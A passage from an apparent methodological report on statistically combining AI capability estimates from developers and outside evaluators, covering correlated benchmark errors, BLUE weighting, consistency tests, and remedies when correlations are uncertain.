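The formula assumes that the developer and the third party share all of their error on a benchmark they both use. This is correct if one copied the other's score. If each ran the benchmark itself, chance and harness differences make part of the error specific to each. If about 73% of the error variance is shared, as with single runs on GPQA Diamond, the correlation in the example falls from 0.34 to 0.25.

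The assumption that different benchmarks have independent errors is more dangerous. A model that is better at tests than at real work will do too well on most of them. If the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of r, the correlation between the indices becomes

ρ = [k + (n₁n₂ − k)r] / √(n₁n₂ × (1 + (n₁ − 1)r) × (1 + (n₂ − 1)r))

When r is only 0.1, the correlation in the example rises from 0.34 to 0.78. With no shared benchmarks, it would still be 0.69. Averaging removes the errors specific to each benchmark and leaves the weak error they all have in common.

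If METR had averaged the 212 scores it received, and those scores included all 46 benchmarks in the AECI, the simple formula would give a correlation of 0.47 between the errors in the two averages. But Anthropic supplied all 212 scores, and errors in its harness or training data could affect many of them. If r, the correlation between the errors in any two scores, is 0.1, the correlation between the errors in the averages is 0.93.

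An index like the AECI also gives some benchmarks more influence than others. The covariance is then a sum over the shared benchmarks, where each term is the product of the benchmark's weights in the two indices and the variance of its error. Anthropic could calculate this without revealing its internal tests. Even knowing just the number of benchmarks that each AECI score shares with Epoch's index would help.

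### What paired scores can reveal

Matched pairs provide a check on these calculations. Subtracting one score from the other removes the true capability, leaving only the difference between the errors. The variance of that gap is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

so errors that usually move together produce small gaps. An analyst who knows the standard errors can solve for the correlation:

ρ = (σ₁² + σ₂² − s²(gap)) / (2σ₁σ₂)

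In Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own, the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.65 points, and Epoch's standard errors are typically 2.7 points. If the developers' standard errors are the same size, the correlation between the developers' errors and Epoch's is 1 − 1.65² / (2 × 2.7²), or about 0.81.

The assumption of equal errors matters surprisingly little here. When the gaps vary less than one side's standard error, the correlation can't be lower than

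√(1 − s²(gap) / σ₂²)

whatever the other side's standard error. For the GPQA scores this minimum is 0.79. The small number of pairs is a bigger problem. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, eight of them are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Without Mistral Large, the estimate rises to 0.93.

The correlation between the scores themselves is a poor measure of how far the errors are shared. Across the eight models, the developers' scores and Epoch's have a correlation of 0.99, but this is mostly because GPT-5 is much better than Mistral Large. The two sets of scores would be almost as closely correlated if their errors were independent.

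Most of the 0.81 correlation comes from the choice of questions, so it matters only if the target capability is broader than those 198 questions. If the target is accuracy on the 198 alone, the same gaps would fit two independent errors of about 1.2 points each.

Results for individual questions give a more direct estimate. If two testers use the same questions to estimate a model's performance on the wider set those questions come from, the errors in their scores have the same correlation as their results across the questions. GPT-5 Pro's two runs on the hardest tier of FrontierMath have a correlation of 0.62. Epoch did both runs, so this figure shows how much error two scores can share just because they use the same questions.

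Neither method can detect an error that changes both scores equally and is missing from the standard errors. Suppose that training on test data had shifted both scores in each GPQA pair by the same unknown amount, typically 3 points. The gaps would not change, but the full standard errors would be about 4 points and the correlation would be 0.92. Gaps measure private error well, but estimating the shared error always requires other evidence, such as the number of questions or a comparison with unpublished tasks.

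### Adding a third source

Comparing two sources can't reveal which is less accurate, because an error in either could cause a large gap between them. Adding a third source makes it possible to tell, if all three have independent errors. This method is often named after the statistician Frank Grubbs, and physicists who compare clocks call it the three-cornered hat.

All three sources estimate the same models on the same scale. Call the variances of their pairwise gaps V₁₂, V₁₃ and V₂₃. With independent errors, V₁₂ is σ₁² + σ₂², and likewise for the other pairs. Adding the two that involve source 1 and subtracting the third leaves twice the variance of source 1:

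σ₁² = (V₁₂ + V₁₃ − V₂₃) / 2

Suppose a developer has an error variance of 4 and two outsiders, A and B, have variances of 9 and 6. If all three errors are independent, the gaps between their estimates will have variances of 13 (developer and A), 10 (developer and B) and 15 (A and B), and the formula recovers the correct error variance for each. But if the developer and A share benchmarks, the variance of their gap will shrink. The table shows what happens when their errors have a covariance of 3 and B's remain independent.

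| Source | True error variance | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when the developer and A share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Outsider A | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Outsider B | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The two sources that share errors now look more accurate than they are, and the independent one looks less accurate. Weights based on these figures would favour the developer and A because they agree with each other. With a covariance of 5, the developer's estimated variance would be −1. A true variance cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is a useful warning of shared error, although chance can also produce one when there are few models.

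If all three sources share an error, it cancels out of every gap between their estimates. All three estimated variances are too low by the same amount, yet the results look normal. Four sources give six gaps, enough in principle to estimate the four variances and up to two covariances, but an error common to all four would still be invisible.

Anthropic, Epoch and METR are the obvious three sources for an Anthropic model, but they are not independent because they exchange scores. METR's newer work, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), may offer a better third source. It uses METR's own evaluations of public models, but an analyst would first have to remove METR's tests from Epoch's index. CAISI's private software test, PortBench, could also be the third source, but only for coding ability. In either case, all three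 sources would need to have tested the same models, preferably several dozen.

### Resampling the benchmarks together

Anyone with the individual benchmark scores behind two indices can estimate their correlation directly by changing the benchmarks and checking whether the indices move together.

1. **List every benchmark that either index uses.** With 46 in one, 12 in the other and 8 in both, there are 50.
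2. **Draw 50 at random, allowing repeats.** Some benchmarks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. **Recalculate both indices from the same draw.** A benchmark that appears twice counts twice in each index that uses it, and a missing one drops out of both.
4. **Repeat this about 1,000 times.** Record the model's two scores each time.
5. **Calculate the correlation between the two columns of scores.** Their standard deviations also estimate the part of each standard error that comes from the choice of benchmarks.

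Both indices have to use the same draw. If each side resamples its benchmarks separately, as developers and outsiders do when they calculate their own error bars, the correlation between the two columns will be near zero even if the indices are identical.

This method accounts for the benchmarks' different weights, which the overlap formula leaves out. When the benchmarks fall into families, such as coding or mathematics, the analyst should draw whole families, because drawing single tests would treat related errors as independent. If there are only a few families, the result will be rough.

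Anthropic could do this now. It already refits the AECI on 100 random subsets of benchmarks, and it has used Epoch's public scores, so it could recalculate a copy of Epoch's index on matching subsets. Because each subset contains only 80% of the benchmarks, the standard errors would be too small, but the covariance and the variances would shrink by about the same factor, so the correlation would need no correction. With 100 subsets, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.34 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

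An outsider can use only the scores Anthropic has published, which exclude most of the internal tests. Resampling also can't produce a kind of test that neither side has used. If a model recognises nearly every benchmark as a test, each draw will contain the same error, so the correlation will not reflect it. The analyst has to add it as a common error with a rough size, as in the table of causes, and recalculate the correlation with a smaller and a larger size.

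## Computing the best linear unbiased estimate

A short calculation gives the weights from the standard errors and correlations of the bias-corrected estimates. BLUE is an application of generalised least squares, which *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) traces to a 1935 paper by the mathematician A. C. Aitken. *How to Combine Correlated Estimates of a Single Physical Quantity* (Lyons, Gibaut and Clifford, 1988) introduced BLUE to particle physics, where one experiment often produces several estimates from the same data.

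This section uses one invented example throughout. A developer estimates its new model's score on a capability index at 164, with a standard error of 2 points. An outside organisation estimates it at 160, with a standard error of 3. Both estimates are on the same scale, and the analyst has already subtracted every known bias.

### Deriving the weights

The error covariance matrix, Σ, holds the variance of each estimate's error and the covariance of each pair. (Σ is the name of the matrix here, not a summation sign.)

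| | Developer | External |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | σ₁² = 4 | ρσ₁σ₂ = 6ρ |
| External | ρσ₁σ₂ = 6ρ | σ₂² = 9 |

The combined estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If each estimate is right on average, the combination is also right on average as long as the weights sum to one. Many pairs of weights do, and BLUE is the pair that makes the variance of the combination as small as possible. In matrix form that variance is w′Σw, where w is the column of weights and w′ is the same column written as a row. For two sources,

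w′Σw = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

We find the minimum using Lagrange multipliers. Below, **1** is a column of ones, so **1**′w is the sum of the weights.

1. Write down w′Σw − 2λ(**1**′w − 1), where λ is an unknown number.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. This gives Σw = λ**1**.
3. Multiply both sides by the inverse of Σ, which gives w = λΣ⁻¹**1**.
4. Choose λ so that the weights sum to one, which requires λ = 1 / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**).

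The weights and the variance of the combined estimate are therefore

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

variance = 1 / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

Each estimate's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse of the covariance matrix, divided by the total of all the rows. If ρ is 0.5, the covariance in the example is 3. The rows of the inverse are then (9/27, −3/27) and (−3/27, 4/27), whose sums are 6/27 and 1/27. The total is 7/27, so the developer's weight is 6/7, the third party's is 1/7, and the combined variance is 27/7, or about 3.86.

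These weights are the best ones because they meet the condition in step 2, that every source's error has the same covariance with the error of the combination. If one source had a lower covariance than another, shifting a little weight to it from the other would reduce the combination's variance. With weights of 6/7 and 1/7, the covariance is 27/7 for both sources, so no such shift would reduce the variance.

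### The formulas for two sources

With only two sources, nobody needs to invert a matrix:

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

w₂ = 1 − w₁

variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When ρ is zero, each weight is proportional to 1 / σ², which is the familiar inverse-variance weighting. The developer's weight is then 9/13.

| Correlation (ρ) | Developer's weight | Combined estimate | Standard error |
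|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 162.8 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 163.4 | 1.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 164.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 164.9 | 1.95 |
| 0.95 | 2.06 | 168.3 | 1.48 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 moves the estimate by only 0.7 points, but it removes nearly all the benefit of having a second source. The combined estimate has a standard error of 1.96, compared with 2 for the developer's estimate alone.

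Lista describes another way to get the same answer when the correlation is fairly low. This method treats the covariance, 3, as the variance of an error common to both estimates. The private variances are then 4 − 3 = 1 for the developer and 9 − 3 = 6 for the third party. Inverse-variance weighting of the private parts gives weights of 6/7 and 1/7 and a variance of 6/7, and adding back the common 3 gives 3.86 as before. Even if both sides eliminated their private errors, the combined standard error would still be √3, or 1.7 points.

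### Why a weight can be zero or negative

The external estimate's weight falls to zero when the correlation equals σ₁ / σ₂, the smaller standard error divided by the larger. In the example this is 2/3. If the errors are normally distributed, the average external error for a given developer error is

(ρσ₂ / σ₁) × the developer's error

At a correlation of 2/3 the multiplier is exactly 1, so the external estimate behaves like a copy of the developer's estimate with extra noise. Lyons and colleagues give the example of two analyses of identical data, the second with an additional source of error. BLUE gives the second analysis zero weight.

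Overlapping benchmarks can produce the same result even when the correlation is moderate. If an outsider copies the scores on 12 of a developer's 46 benchmarks, the overlap formula gives a correlation of only 0.51. The ratio of the developer's standard error to the outsider's is also √(12/46), or 0.51, so the outsider's average gets no weight. It adds no information because the developer's average already includes those 12 scores.

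Above the turning point, the multiplier is greater than 1. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.2, so when the developer's estimate is too low, the external estimate is usually even lower. In the example, the external estimate is 4 points below the developer's estimate of 164, which suggests that both are too low. BLUE therefore gives the external estimate a weight of −0.24, which moves the combined estimate away from it, to 164.9.

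The true value often lies outside the range between the two estimates, so a combined estimate outside that range is not necessarily a mistake. In *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, Nisius (2014) simulated five million pairs of estimates. The true value lay outside the range half the time when the errors were independent, and 86% of the time when their correlation was 0.9. At a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 80%. If Σ is right, an analyst who refuses negative weights and stays at 164 will have a slightly larger error on average.

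A negative weight requires a shared error that affects the less precise estimate more strongly. The covariance has to be larger than the developer's own variance, which is impossible if every shared error moves both estimates by the same amount. For example, both sides might use a harness that cuts off long tasks, and the outsider's tests might contain more long tasks. If this error typically moves the developer's figure by 1.75 points and the outsider's by 2.75, the covariance is 4.8 and the correlation is 0.8. According to Valassi and Chierici, a negative weight helps because the less precise source is more sensitive to the shared error, so comparing the two helps to remove that error from the more precise one. An analyst who gets a negative weight should be able to identify the shared error that produced it.

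### When the inputs to BLUE are wrong

The argument for negative weights depends on knowing the correlation. Lyons and Chapon (2018), in *Combining parameter values or p-values*, accept that an estimate outside the range of the two inputs is reasonable, but warn that it is sensitive to the standard errors and the correlation, so combining highly correlated values may not be sensible. In the example, raising the correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the combined estimate from 166.5 to 168.3. At a correlation of 1, the formula gives 172 with a standard error of zero, which would mean that both estimates missed the true value by four of their own standard errors.

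The next table shows what happens when the analyst assumes one correlation and the true one is different.

| Assumed correlation | True correlation | Standard error the analyst reports | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 2.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 2.48 |

Wrongly assuming independence makes the error bar too short, but the weights are still nearly as good as the best possible. The mistakes in the other two rows are more harmful because they make the combined estimate less precise than the developer's figure alone.

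Negative weights also reverse the direction of a bias. Suppose the external estimate is still 3 points too low because the analyst missed a problem with its harness. With independent errors, this bias makes the combined estimate 0.9 points too low. At an assumed correlation of 0.95, the external weight is −1.06, and the same bias makes the combined estimate 3.2 points too high.

Economists have had similar trouble when combining forecasts. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) find in *Too similar to combine?* that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights are then very uncertain. More generally, forecast combinations with estimated optimal weights often perform poorly, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues try to explain why in *The forecast combination puzzle*.

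Lyons and Chapon suggest a simpler approach for teams that analyse more or less the same data. The teams should choose the main result by its expected precision, not by which answer they prefer, and use the other analyses to confirm it. A developer and an outsider who used the same tests would therefore publish the more precise figure and report the other as a check.

Standard errors that depend on the scores can also bias the combined estimate. Suppose two testers each run a model on 100 fresh questions, and it scores 90% with one and 80% with the other. The usual formula gives standard errors of 3 and 4 points. Inverse-variance weighting then gives the higher score 64% of the weight and produces an estimate of 86.4%, although the two tests are equally informative and the pooled score is 85%. Above 50%, a score that is too high by chance gets a smaller standard error than one that is too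 low, so the combined estimate tends to be too high. Lista suggests recalculating both standard errors at the combined value and repeating until the estimate stops changing. Here the standard errors become equal after the first recalculation, and the estimate is 85%.

### Testing whether the estimates agree

The combined standard error depends on the two individual standard errors and the correlation, but not on how far apart the estimates are. If the outsider in the example had reported 140 instead of 160, BLUE would still give a standard error of 1.66 at a correlation of zero. The analyst therefore has to check separately that the two estimates are compatible.

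The check compares the gap between the estimates with its own standard error:

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This shrinks as the correlation rises. The gap in the example is 4 points.

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 0.67 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3% |
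| 0.95 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.2% |

A 4-point gap is unremarkable if the errors are independent but very unlikely if their correlation is 0.95. With that correlation, the gap should typically be little more than a point. A noticeable gap despite a high assumed correlation therefore suggests that something is wrong with the inputs. One of the estimates may have a bias that the analyst missed, the two may measure different things, the standard errors may be too small, or the assumed correlation may be too high.

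Physicists know a version of this problem as Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle. Two estimates, 1.0 and 1.5, have standard errors in the ratio 1 to 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, as in the fourth row of the table. BLUE combines them into 0.88, which is less than either estimate and which many people find absurd. Nisius attributes this to the inputs. Given the assumed errors, a gap that large would occur only 1.5% of the time, so any combination of the two is questionable. When he changed the second estimate to 1.25 and kept its standard error, the gap was no longer unusual and the combined value was 0.94.

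If the test fails, the analyst should recheck the earlier steps, starting with the settings and scoring rules and then the bias corrections. Lowering the correlation until the pair passes would only hide the problem, because a single gap between two estimates is very weak evidence about their correlation. If the cause remains unknown, publishing the two estimates side by side is safer than combining them.

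Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the test can easily miss a bias of several points in one source. In the example, if the errors are independent, the gap must exceed 7.1 points to be significant at the 5% level.

### Adding a third source

Suppose a second outsider tests the same model with its own questions and its own harness, and reports 161 with a standard error of 3. Its errors are independent of those of the developer and the first outsider. The developer and the first outsider share some of their data, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

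| | Developer | Outsider A | Outsider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Outsider A | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Outsider B | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The rows of the inverse matrix add up to 6/27, 1/27 and 3/27, which gives these weights:

| Source | Estimate | Standard error | Weight with the shared data | Weight if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 164 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
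| Outsider A | 160 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Outsider B | 161 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The two third-party evaluators are equally precise, but B gets three times A's weight because A repeats part of what the developer already measured. The combined estimate is 162.7 with a standard error of 1.64. Ignoring this overlap would give an estimate of 162.4 with a standard error of 1.46.

Because B's errors are uncorrelated with the developer's and A's, an analyst could also combine the developer's estimate with A's first, then add B's, and get the same answer. If B's errors were correlated with either of theirs, the second step would need the covariance between B's estimate and the combined one.

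Lyons and colleagues combined four real estimates of a particle's lifetime, based on overlapping sets of events. Two of the estimates had nearly equal standard errors, yet one received a weight of 0.14 and the other 0.04, because the second shared more error with the rest. Treating all four as independent would have made the combined standard error about a third too small.

With more than two sources, the consistency test needs a single measure of disagreement. If x is the column of estimates and x̂ is the combined value, the measure is

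S = (x − x̂**1**)′Σ⁻¹(x − x̂**1**)

BLUE is also the value of x̂ that minimises S, which is how generalised least squares finds it. If the errors are normal and Σ is right, S follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of sources. For the three sources above, S is 2.7 with two degrees of freedom. A value at least that large would occur about 25% of the time, so the estimates are compatible. For two sources, S is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap's standard error, then squared.

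Comparing the sources in pairs can help locate a problem. *BLUE* (Nisius, 2020) gives an artificial example in which the chi-square values for the three pairs are 3.0, 4.3 and 0.25. The two large values both involve the same estimate. Nisius recommends including such an estimate only after a careful search has shown that a systematic error is unlikely.

A source's weight is a poor guide to its usefulness. Valassi and Chierici combine three measurements with weights of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.3. Dropping the one with the negative weight would raise the combined standard error from 2.45 to 2.78. Even a source with zero weight has some value, because it contributes to the consistency test.

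### How many independent sources there are

People often take comfort from the number of organisations that have tested a model. When all the estimates are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation, BLUE gives them equal weights. The combined variance is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

which is the variance that a smaller number of independent sources would give. That effective number is

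n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of sources | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". At the correlation of 0.73 for single runs on GPQA Diamond, ten testers would provide only as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

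The formula doesn't apply directly to sources with different standard errors, but we can compare variances instead. In the two-source example, the developer's estimate has a variance of 4, and the combined estimate has a variance of 2.77 when the errors are independent, so the combined estimate is equivalent to 1.44 independent developer estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, it is equivalent to only 1.04.

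An outsider can therefore contribute more by being different than by being precise. With a standard error of 3 and a correlation of 0.5, the external estimate brings the combined standard error down to 1.96. An independent external estimate with a standard error of 8 would bring it down to 1.94. Nisius gives physicists similar advice. Instead of reusing a method that worked for one estimate, they should look for alternatives that lower the correlation, even if the new estimate is less precise. For an AI evaluator with a limited budget, a small set of new tasks may be worth more than a large rerun of the developer's benchmarks. (The new tasks still have to measure the same target capability.)

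### When BLUE equals a Bayesian posterior

Readers usually want to know how likely it is that the model's capability lies in a certain range. BLUE answers that question when three conditions hold:

- The errors are jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution.
- The analyst knows Σ.
- Before seeing the estimates, the analyst considers all values of the capability equally plausible (a flat prior).

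The posterior distribution is then normal, with the BLUE as its mean and 1 / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**) as its variance. At a correlation of 0.5, the capability in the example lies between 159.6 and 167.3 with 95% probability.

A flat prior is often unrealistic, because earlier models give some idea of where a new one will fall. If the prior is normal and its error is independent of the errors in the other estimates, it works like one more source. Suppose a trend predicts 160 for the new model with a standard error of 4. Adding this to the two estimates, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, changes the combined figure from 163.4 to 162.8 and the standard error from 1.96 to 1.76. But if the trend comes from an index that shares benchmarks with the developer's or the third party's estimate, its error may not be independent, in which case it needs its own covariances in Σ.

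If the errors aren't normally distributed, BLUE still has the smallest variance of any unbiased weighted sum, but a method that isn't a weighted sum may do better. For instance, if a harness usually works well but occasionally fails badly, it is best to distrust a very low score, but BLUE gives the harness's score the same weight however low it is.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an early paper on the Bayesian approach, reports that the combined distribution is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". When the analyst is unsure of the correlation, the posterior is an average over the correlation's plausible values, and no single set of BLUE weights describes it.

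## Choosing weights when the correlation is uncertain

The BLUE formula requires a known correlation, but analysts usually have to estimate it from very little evidence. Suppose later testing has established the true capability of eight earlier models, so an analyst can calculate the developer's and the third party's errors on each. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, assuming the errors are roughly normally distributed.

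| Past models | 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

These intervals are optimistic for AI, because nobody observes a model's true capability and matched pairs reveal only the gap between two errors.

Assuming the wrong correlation can make the combined estimate less precise than one of its inputs and understate its standard error. In the running example, the developer puts a model at 164 with a standard error of 2, and the outsider puts it at 160 with a standard error of 3. An analyst who assumes independent errors when the correlation is 0.8 reports a standard error of 1.66 for the combined estimate, but the true figure is 2.19, which is larger than the developer's 2.

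### The estimate across the plausible range

The simplest remedy is to plot the combined estimate against the correlation. With eight past models, the plot covers correlations from −0.3 to 0.9. The estimate rises from 162.6 at a correlation of −0.3 to 164.0 at 0.67, where the external estimate gets no weight, and then to 166.5 at 0.9. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate therefore comes from the top fifth of the correlation range.

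Nisius derived formulas for the slope of this curve. In the example, raising the correlation by 0.1 moves the estimate by about 0.07 points when the correlation is near zero, 0.24 points when it is near 0.5 and 1 point when it is near 0.8. The estimate also depends on the ratio of the standard errors. At a correlation of 0.5, raising that ratio from 1.5 to 1.65 moves the estimate by about 0.2 points.

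A plot requires only a plausible range for the correlation, but it doesn't give a single combined estimate. To get one, the analyst can assign a probability to each possible correlation and average the resulting estimates, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 seem equally likely at first. A 4-point gap between the developer and third-party estimates is more likely if the correlation is low, so the probabilities become about 46%, 38% and 16%. The averaged estimate is 163.5. Its standard error, including the uncertainty about the correlation, is 2.0, which is no smaller than that of the developer's estimate alone.

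### Barring negative weights

Another remedy is to minimise the variance as usual but forbid negative weights. This changes nothing when the correlation is below the turning point. Above it, the developer's estimate gets all the weight, and the combined estimate stays at 164 with a standard error of 2.0.

When the evidence for a high correlation is weak, keeping the combined estimate within the range between the developer and third-party estimates is a sensible precaution. If the analyst assumes a correlation of 0.9 and is correct, allowing a negative weight on one estimate lowers the standard error from 2.0 to 1.76. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same weight raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.85, an increase more than three times as large as the possible reduction. Nisius calls methods that always stay within the range "wrong by construction", because the true value usually lies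 outside it when the correlation is high, and he is right if the correlation is known.

### Equal and shrunken weights

Choosing equal weights doesn't require an estimate of the correlation, but calculating the average's standard error does. The equally weighted average is 162.0, with a standard error of 1.80 if the errors are independent and 2.18 if their correlation is 0.5. The average is less precise than the developer's figure alone whenever the correlation exceeds 0.25. If one source's standard error is more than √3 (about 1.7) times the other's, the average is less precise than the better source alone even when the errors are independent.

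Shrinkage is a compromise between an estimated covariance matrix and a simple one:

Σ(shrunk) = (1 − δ) × Σ(estimated) + δ × Σ(simple)

The multiplier δ lies between 0 and 1. If the simple matrix keeps both variances and sets the covariance to zero, a δ of one half turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.25. The developer's weight becomes 0.75 and the estimate 163.0. If the simple matrix also gives both sources the same variance, the developer's weight falls to 0.63 and the estimate to 162.5. Both choices assume that the simple matrix is roughly right.

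Shrinkage helps because BLUE uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, and when errors are highly correlated, inverting the matrix magnifies small mistakes in its entries. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) shows that errors in this inverse limit the accuracy of both the weights and the reported variance.

When the two sides plainly share benchmarks, the correlation the analyst calculated from the list of shared errors is a better target than zero. Suppose eight past models give a correlation of 0.8, while the estimate from the list is 0.4, give or take about 0.25. Weighting the two correlations by their precision gives about 0.56, which is below the turning point. The combined capability estimate is then 163.6.

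### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection comes from sensor fusion, the branch of engineering that merges readings from several instruments. It assumes that the standard errors are correct and nothing at all about the correlation. For two estimates of a single quantity, it sets the combined variance, P, with

1/P = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. The developer's weight is ωP/σ₁², and the outsider gets the rest. P is never smaller than the true variance of this combination, whatever the correlation. The analyst chooses the ω that makes P smallest.

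In the example, 1/P is a weighted average of 1/4 and 1/9, so it is largest when ω is 1, and the method returns the developer's estimate alone, 164 with a standard error of 2.0. No other weights could guarantee a smaller standard error, because at a correlation of 0.67 even the best combination has a standard error of 2.0.

Covariance intersection is more useful when the developer and the third party each estimate several quantities. If the developer is more precise on coding and the third party on mathematics, the method can draw on both estimates. For a single index score, it selects the more precise estimate.

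An analyst who worries about a hidden bias in the developer's estimate may still want to include the third-party estimate. Setting ω to one half gives the same weights as treating the errors as independent. The combined estimate is then 162.8, with a guaranteed standard error of 2.35.

The next table fixes the weights that each method chooses and shows how precise the combination really is under three correlations.

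| Method | Estimate | Standard error if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE, assuming 0.9 | 166.5 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 1.76 |
| BLUE, assuming 0.5 | 163.4 | 1.77 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| Shrunk halfway from 0.5 to zero | 163.0 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 2.20 |
| BLUE, assuming zero | 162.8 | 1.66 | 2.01 | 2.25 |
| Equal weights | 162.0 | 1.80 | 2.18 | 2.44 |
| Developer alone | 164.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

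Apart from the first row, the methods' estimates differ by at most 2 points and their standard errors by less than half a point.

### Why the largest correlation isn't always cautious

Physicists who can't measure a correlation often set it to 100% and call this conservative. Valassi and Chierici argue that an assumption is conservative only if it is more likely to make the combined error too large than too small. Above the turning point, a higher correlation shrinks the combined error, so assuming full correlation can fall short of being conservative.

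In practice, analysts assign a correlation to each shared error separately. If a shared error typically moves the two estimates by s₁ and s₂, and the rest of their errors are independent, the most cautious correlation for it is

σ₁² / (s₁s₂)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here σ₁ is the full standard error of the estimate that the shared error affects less. Suppose a harness problem moves the developer's figure by 1 point and the outsider's by 1.5. The formula gives 4 / 1.5, which is above 1, so assuming full correlation is cautious. If the same problem moves them by 1.75 and 2.75 points, the formula gives 0.83, and assuming full correlation would understate the combined error.

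### How much information each source adds

Because BLUE weights can be negative, some physicists have ranked measurements by the absolute size of their weights. Valassi and Chierici reject this. In their example with weights of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.3, the first measurement's "relative importance" is 25%, but combining the other two measurements first would raise it to 40%.

They use Fisher information instead, which for normal errors is 1 divided by the variance. One of their measures compares the information in a source by itself with the information in the combination. The other is the share of the combined information that would disappear without that source. This is how the external estimate does in the running example:

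| Correlation | BLUE weight | Information by itself | Information lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 43% | 4% |
| 0.8 | −24% | 42% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the external estimate alone has 43% as much information as the combination, but the developer's estimate already contains nearly all of it. Valassi and Chierici advise against using any of these figures to rank sources, because part of the information comes from the correlation between the sources and can't be attributed to either one.

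### Reducing overstated correlations

When a combination has negative weights and nobody can measure the correlations properly, Valassi and Chierici offer three ways to reduce them:

1. Multiply the correlations by factors between 0 and 1, and search for the factors that make the combined variance largest. There can be one factor for everything, one for each cause of error, or one for each pair of sources.
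2. Remove the source with the most negative weight, recalculate, and repeat until no negative weights remain.
3. Cap the covariance from each shared error at the smaller of the two variances it causes. They call this "onionization", after the layered pattern it produces in the matrix.

They test these on four invented measurements of one quantity: 95, 144, 115 and 122, with standard errors of about 18, 45, 21 and 25. The first three fully share two causes of error, one of which affects the second measurement far more than the first or third.

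| Treatment of the correlations | Combined estimate | Standard error | Weight of the second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as assumed | 101.3 | 12.8 | −12% |
| One factor for all | 105.2 | 13.0 | −6% |
| One factor for each cause | 107.3 | 13.2 | −2% |
| One factor for each pair | 108.2 | 13.4 | 0% |
| Negative weights removed | 108.2 | 13.4 | None |
| Onionization | 109.2 | 13.1 | 2% |
| All set to zero | 110.1 | 11.5 | 7% |

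The three remedies raise the standard error by at most 5% but move the estimate by 4 to 8 points, so an analyst who checked only the standard error would think the choice hardly mattered.

A derivative shows which correlation to investigate first. For each shared error and pair of sources, Valassi and Chierici calculate

−2 × w₁ × w₂ × covariance / combined variance

A positive result means that a higher correlation makes the combination look more precise, so overestimating the correlation would overstate the precision. In the paper's example, the largest value is 0.35, for the error that strongly affects the second measurement. Lowering that error's correlation by 1% of its value would remove about 0.35% of the information.

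Nisius objects that automatic reductions ignore what people know about each error. We may know that a developer and an outsider share an answer key but not whether they share a harness bug, so applying the same reduction factor to both makes no sense. The cap in the third method can also make the result less cautious. In his example, capping the covariances lowers the combined standard error from 1.04 to 0.98. Valassi and Chierici themselves say that their recipes can't replace a careful study of the causes.

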